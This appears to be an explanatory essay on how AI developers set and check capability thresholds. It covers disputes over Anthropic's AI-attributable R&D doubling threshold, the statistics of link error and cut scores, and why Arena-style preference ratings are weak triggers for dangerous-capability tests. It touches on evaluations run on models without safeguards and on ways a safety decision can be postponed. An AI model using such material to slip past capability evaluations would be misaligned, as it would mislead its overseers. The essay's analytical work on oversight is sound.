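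Both wordings have been used. In its April and September cards, Anthropic asked whether there was an "AI-attributable" doubling. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, paraphrases the July 2026 version of the policy as requiring two things. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the speed-up must plausibly be due to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

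Cotra also disagrees with Anthropic's April estimate, which implied that researchers must become about 40 times as productive to double progress. In Cotra's simple model, progress comes from training compute and better methods, and finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. Doubling progress then takes a 4- to 9-fold increase in labour at first and perhaps 10-fold later, as ideas become harder to find. In informal polls in October, some Anthropic staff put their own speed-up at 12-fold, which would be enough under Cotra's model but far too little under Anthropic's estimate. METR gave those polls little weight because staff had answered them without much thought.

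A verdict can hide a lot when the estimate is close to the cut-off, as in Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. With any realistic error in that estimate, the true value is almost as likely to be above 2 as below it.

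In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

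Cotra reports that Anthropic, in an early November filing for its stock market listing, said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Under the July wording, expected progress counts as well as observed progress, so a company can act before the slope is certain. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a ratio.

If other companies kept similar indexes, their slope ratios could be compared even without a common scale, because a ratio has no unit. Suppose one company's ratio is 1.9 and another's is 1. The first company may have sped up while the second did not, or the unit of one index may have changed partway through. Running both companies' models on the same benchmarks would help distinguish these explanations.

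### How link error affects a decision

A fixed level on a pairwise scale would face a more basic problem. Suppose a policy requires new safeguards at a rating of 1500, and a new model scores 1480 after its score has been converted to the original scale. The noise in its votes has a standard error of 8 points, and the link to the original scale has a standard error of 15. If the errors are independent, the total is

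√(8² + 15²) = 17.

The threshold is 20 points above the score, or 1.18 standard errors. If the errors follow a bell curve and we have no other information about the model, the chance that its true score is above 1500 is about 12%. A developer who ignored the link error would use a standard error of 8, put the threshold 2.5 standard errors above the score, and report a chance of 0.6%, about a twentieth as large.

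Whether 12% is high enough to act on depends on the cost of each mistake. Let C be the cost of unnecessary safeguards or tests and L the harm from missing a dangerous model. Acting is worthwhile when the chance p of being over the threshold satisfies

p × L > C, or p > C/L.

If a miss is 20 times as costly as a false alarm, the developer should act whenever the chance exceeds 5%. For a bell curve, 5% corresponds to 1.645 standard errors, so the trigger is

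1500 − 1.645 × 17 = 1472.

The 28-point difference is the safety margin. The model at 1480 sets off this trigger, but would not set off one based on measurement error alone:

| Acceptable chance of a miss | Trigger with measurement error only | Trigger with link error included |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1487 | 1472 |
| 1% | 1481 | 1460 |

With this margin, a model whose true level is 1450 would score above 1472 about 10% of the time and receive unnecessary safeguards. Collecting four times as many votes would halve the measurement error to 4 points but only shrink the 5% margin from 28 points to about 26. Halving the link error to 7.5 points would help more, reducing the margin to 18 points.

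If the link puts this year's scores 25 points too low, a threshold of 1500 works like one of 1525 for every release until someone corrects the link. A developer that assesses five models with that link doesn't get five independent chances to notice the mistake, because all five scores share the same error.

Models may also improve between tests, which would use up some of the margin. If a developer's best model gains about 10 points a month and the next test is three months away, the developer should add another 30 points to the margin and act once the model scores 1442.

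### Choosing the cut score

All these calculations assume a threshold of 1500. Linking can keep a cut score in the same place from year to year, but it can't determine where that place should be. Exam boards choose the cut score through standard setting, in which experts describe what a candidate must be able to do and find the corresponding score.

In the Angoff method, a panel imagines a candidate who is only just good enough and estimates the chance that this candidate answers each question correctly. Suppose an exam has 40 questions. The panel puts the chance at 90% for 20 of them, 60% for another ten, and 30% for the last ten. The cut score is the expected number of correct answers,

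20 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.3 = 27.

Linking then adjusts the 27 for harder or easier exams in later years.

The bookmark method uses item response theory. The board sorts the questions by difficulty, and each panel member marks the hardest one that the borderline candidate should still have a good chance, often two in three, of answering correctly. On the Rasch scale, a two-in-three chance requires an ability ln 2, or 0.69 units, above the question's difficulty. Requiring a 50% chance instead would lower the cut score by 0.69 units for the same marked question.

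Experts disagree about where to set the cut score, so it has its own error. Suppose that the cut scores different panels would choose have a standard deviation of 10 points. In the example with the model at 1480, including this raises the total error from 17 to about 20 points and the chance that the model is above the cut score from 12% to 16%.

Anthropic ties several of its cut scores to described abilities. In a code-optimization task, for example, it equates a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic reported a 399-fold speed-up for Mythos Preview, but no longer counts the result as evidence for or against the research threshold, because recent models pass nearly all such tests. In another trial, people had up to 16 hours to write virology protocols with a model's help. Anthropic would have considered an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18 notable. People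 using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, and those using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6.

Anthropic's internal test CoBench shows why even a good threshold needs a way to link scores from different versions of a test. In CoBench, a model works from the company's records as of a past date and tries to find the causes of problems that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff should score at least 85%, and possibly much more. The set of problems grew slightly between August and September, so scores from the two months are not directly comparable, even though the threshold stayed at 85%. Anthropic doesn't expect the new problems to affect scores much, and it could check by comparing models on the problems that appear in both versions.

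Reaching a cut score doesn't always establish that a model has crossed a capability threshold either. On a test of running online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range for a threshold on harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared to be saturated and used simulated people as targets. Those objections are reasonable, but a company that accepts them only after a model has reached the cut score can keep postponing the decision. It would be better to state in advance when a test no longer counts and which test will replace it.

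### Preference ratings and dangerous capabilities

A model rated 1500 is expected to win 64% of its comparisons with a model rated 1400, but the ratings don't show whether either model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Experts could test models rated near 1500 on such tasks and describe what they can do. The evidence would then come from the tests, and the rating would only roughly predict their results.

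Linking can't close this gap, because it makes scores from different periods comparable without changing what they measure. Even a perfectly linked preference rating would still measure which answers voters prefer for the prompts they wrote.

Those prompts would contain little information about rare, dangerous skills. Suppose one vote in 1,000 concerns advanced virology, and a model goes from winning half of these battles to winning all of them while staying the same at everything else. Against an equal opponent, its overall win rate rises from 50% to 50.05% and its rating by about a third of a point, which is too small a change to detect with any realistic number of votes. Voters also can't usually tell whether a laboratory protocol would work, so they might prefer a clear and confident answer that is wrong.

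Safeguards make the mismatch worse. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable 5.1 blocks some requests in biology and cybersecurity that Mythos 5.1 answers. Voters would probably prefer Mythos 5.1 on those prompts, which would give it a higher rating even though the underlying capability is the same. Because that capability would remain if somebody got around the safeguards, Anthropic runs many of its risk tests on versions without them.

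Ratings can also rise without any increase in dangerous capability, as Singh and colleagues' training experiment suggests. A safety rule based on such a rating could require expensive precautions for a model that has mainly learned what Arena's users like.

### Ratings as a trigger for fuller tests

These objections are weaker if a rating is used only to decide when to run better tests. Votes arrive within days of a model's release, cover many kinds of use, and don't depend on benchmarks the developer chose. A large jump in rating suggests the new model differs from the old one in ways that a dangerous-capability test may also detect. A false alarm at this stage leads to some unnecessary testing, whereas one on the threshold itself could delay a release or restrict who may use the model.

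Such a trigger doesn't need a scale that lasts for years. The developer can compare the new model directly with the last model that went through full testing. Suppose the policy calls for full tests when the new model might be more than 30 points stronger. With 3,000 near-even battles, the standard error of the lead is about 6 points, so the developer should start testing at a measured lead of about 20, which is a win rate of 53%. Both models face the same voters and prompts, so there is no link error. Other models can't change the lead because the developer calculates it only from battles between these two.

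A large lead should trigger testing, but a small lead is no reason to skip it, since a model can become much better at virology while its rating barely moves. A developer would still need to run the full tests at fixed intervals and after any training that targets a dangerous field, regardless of the model's rating.
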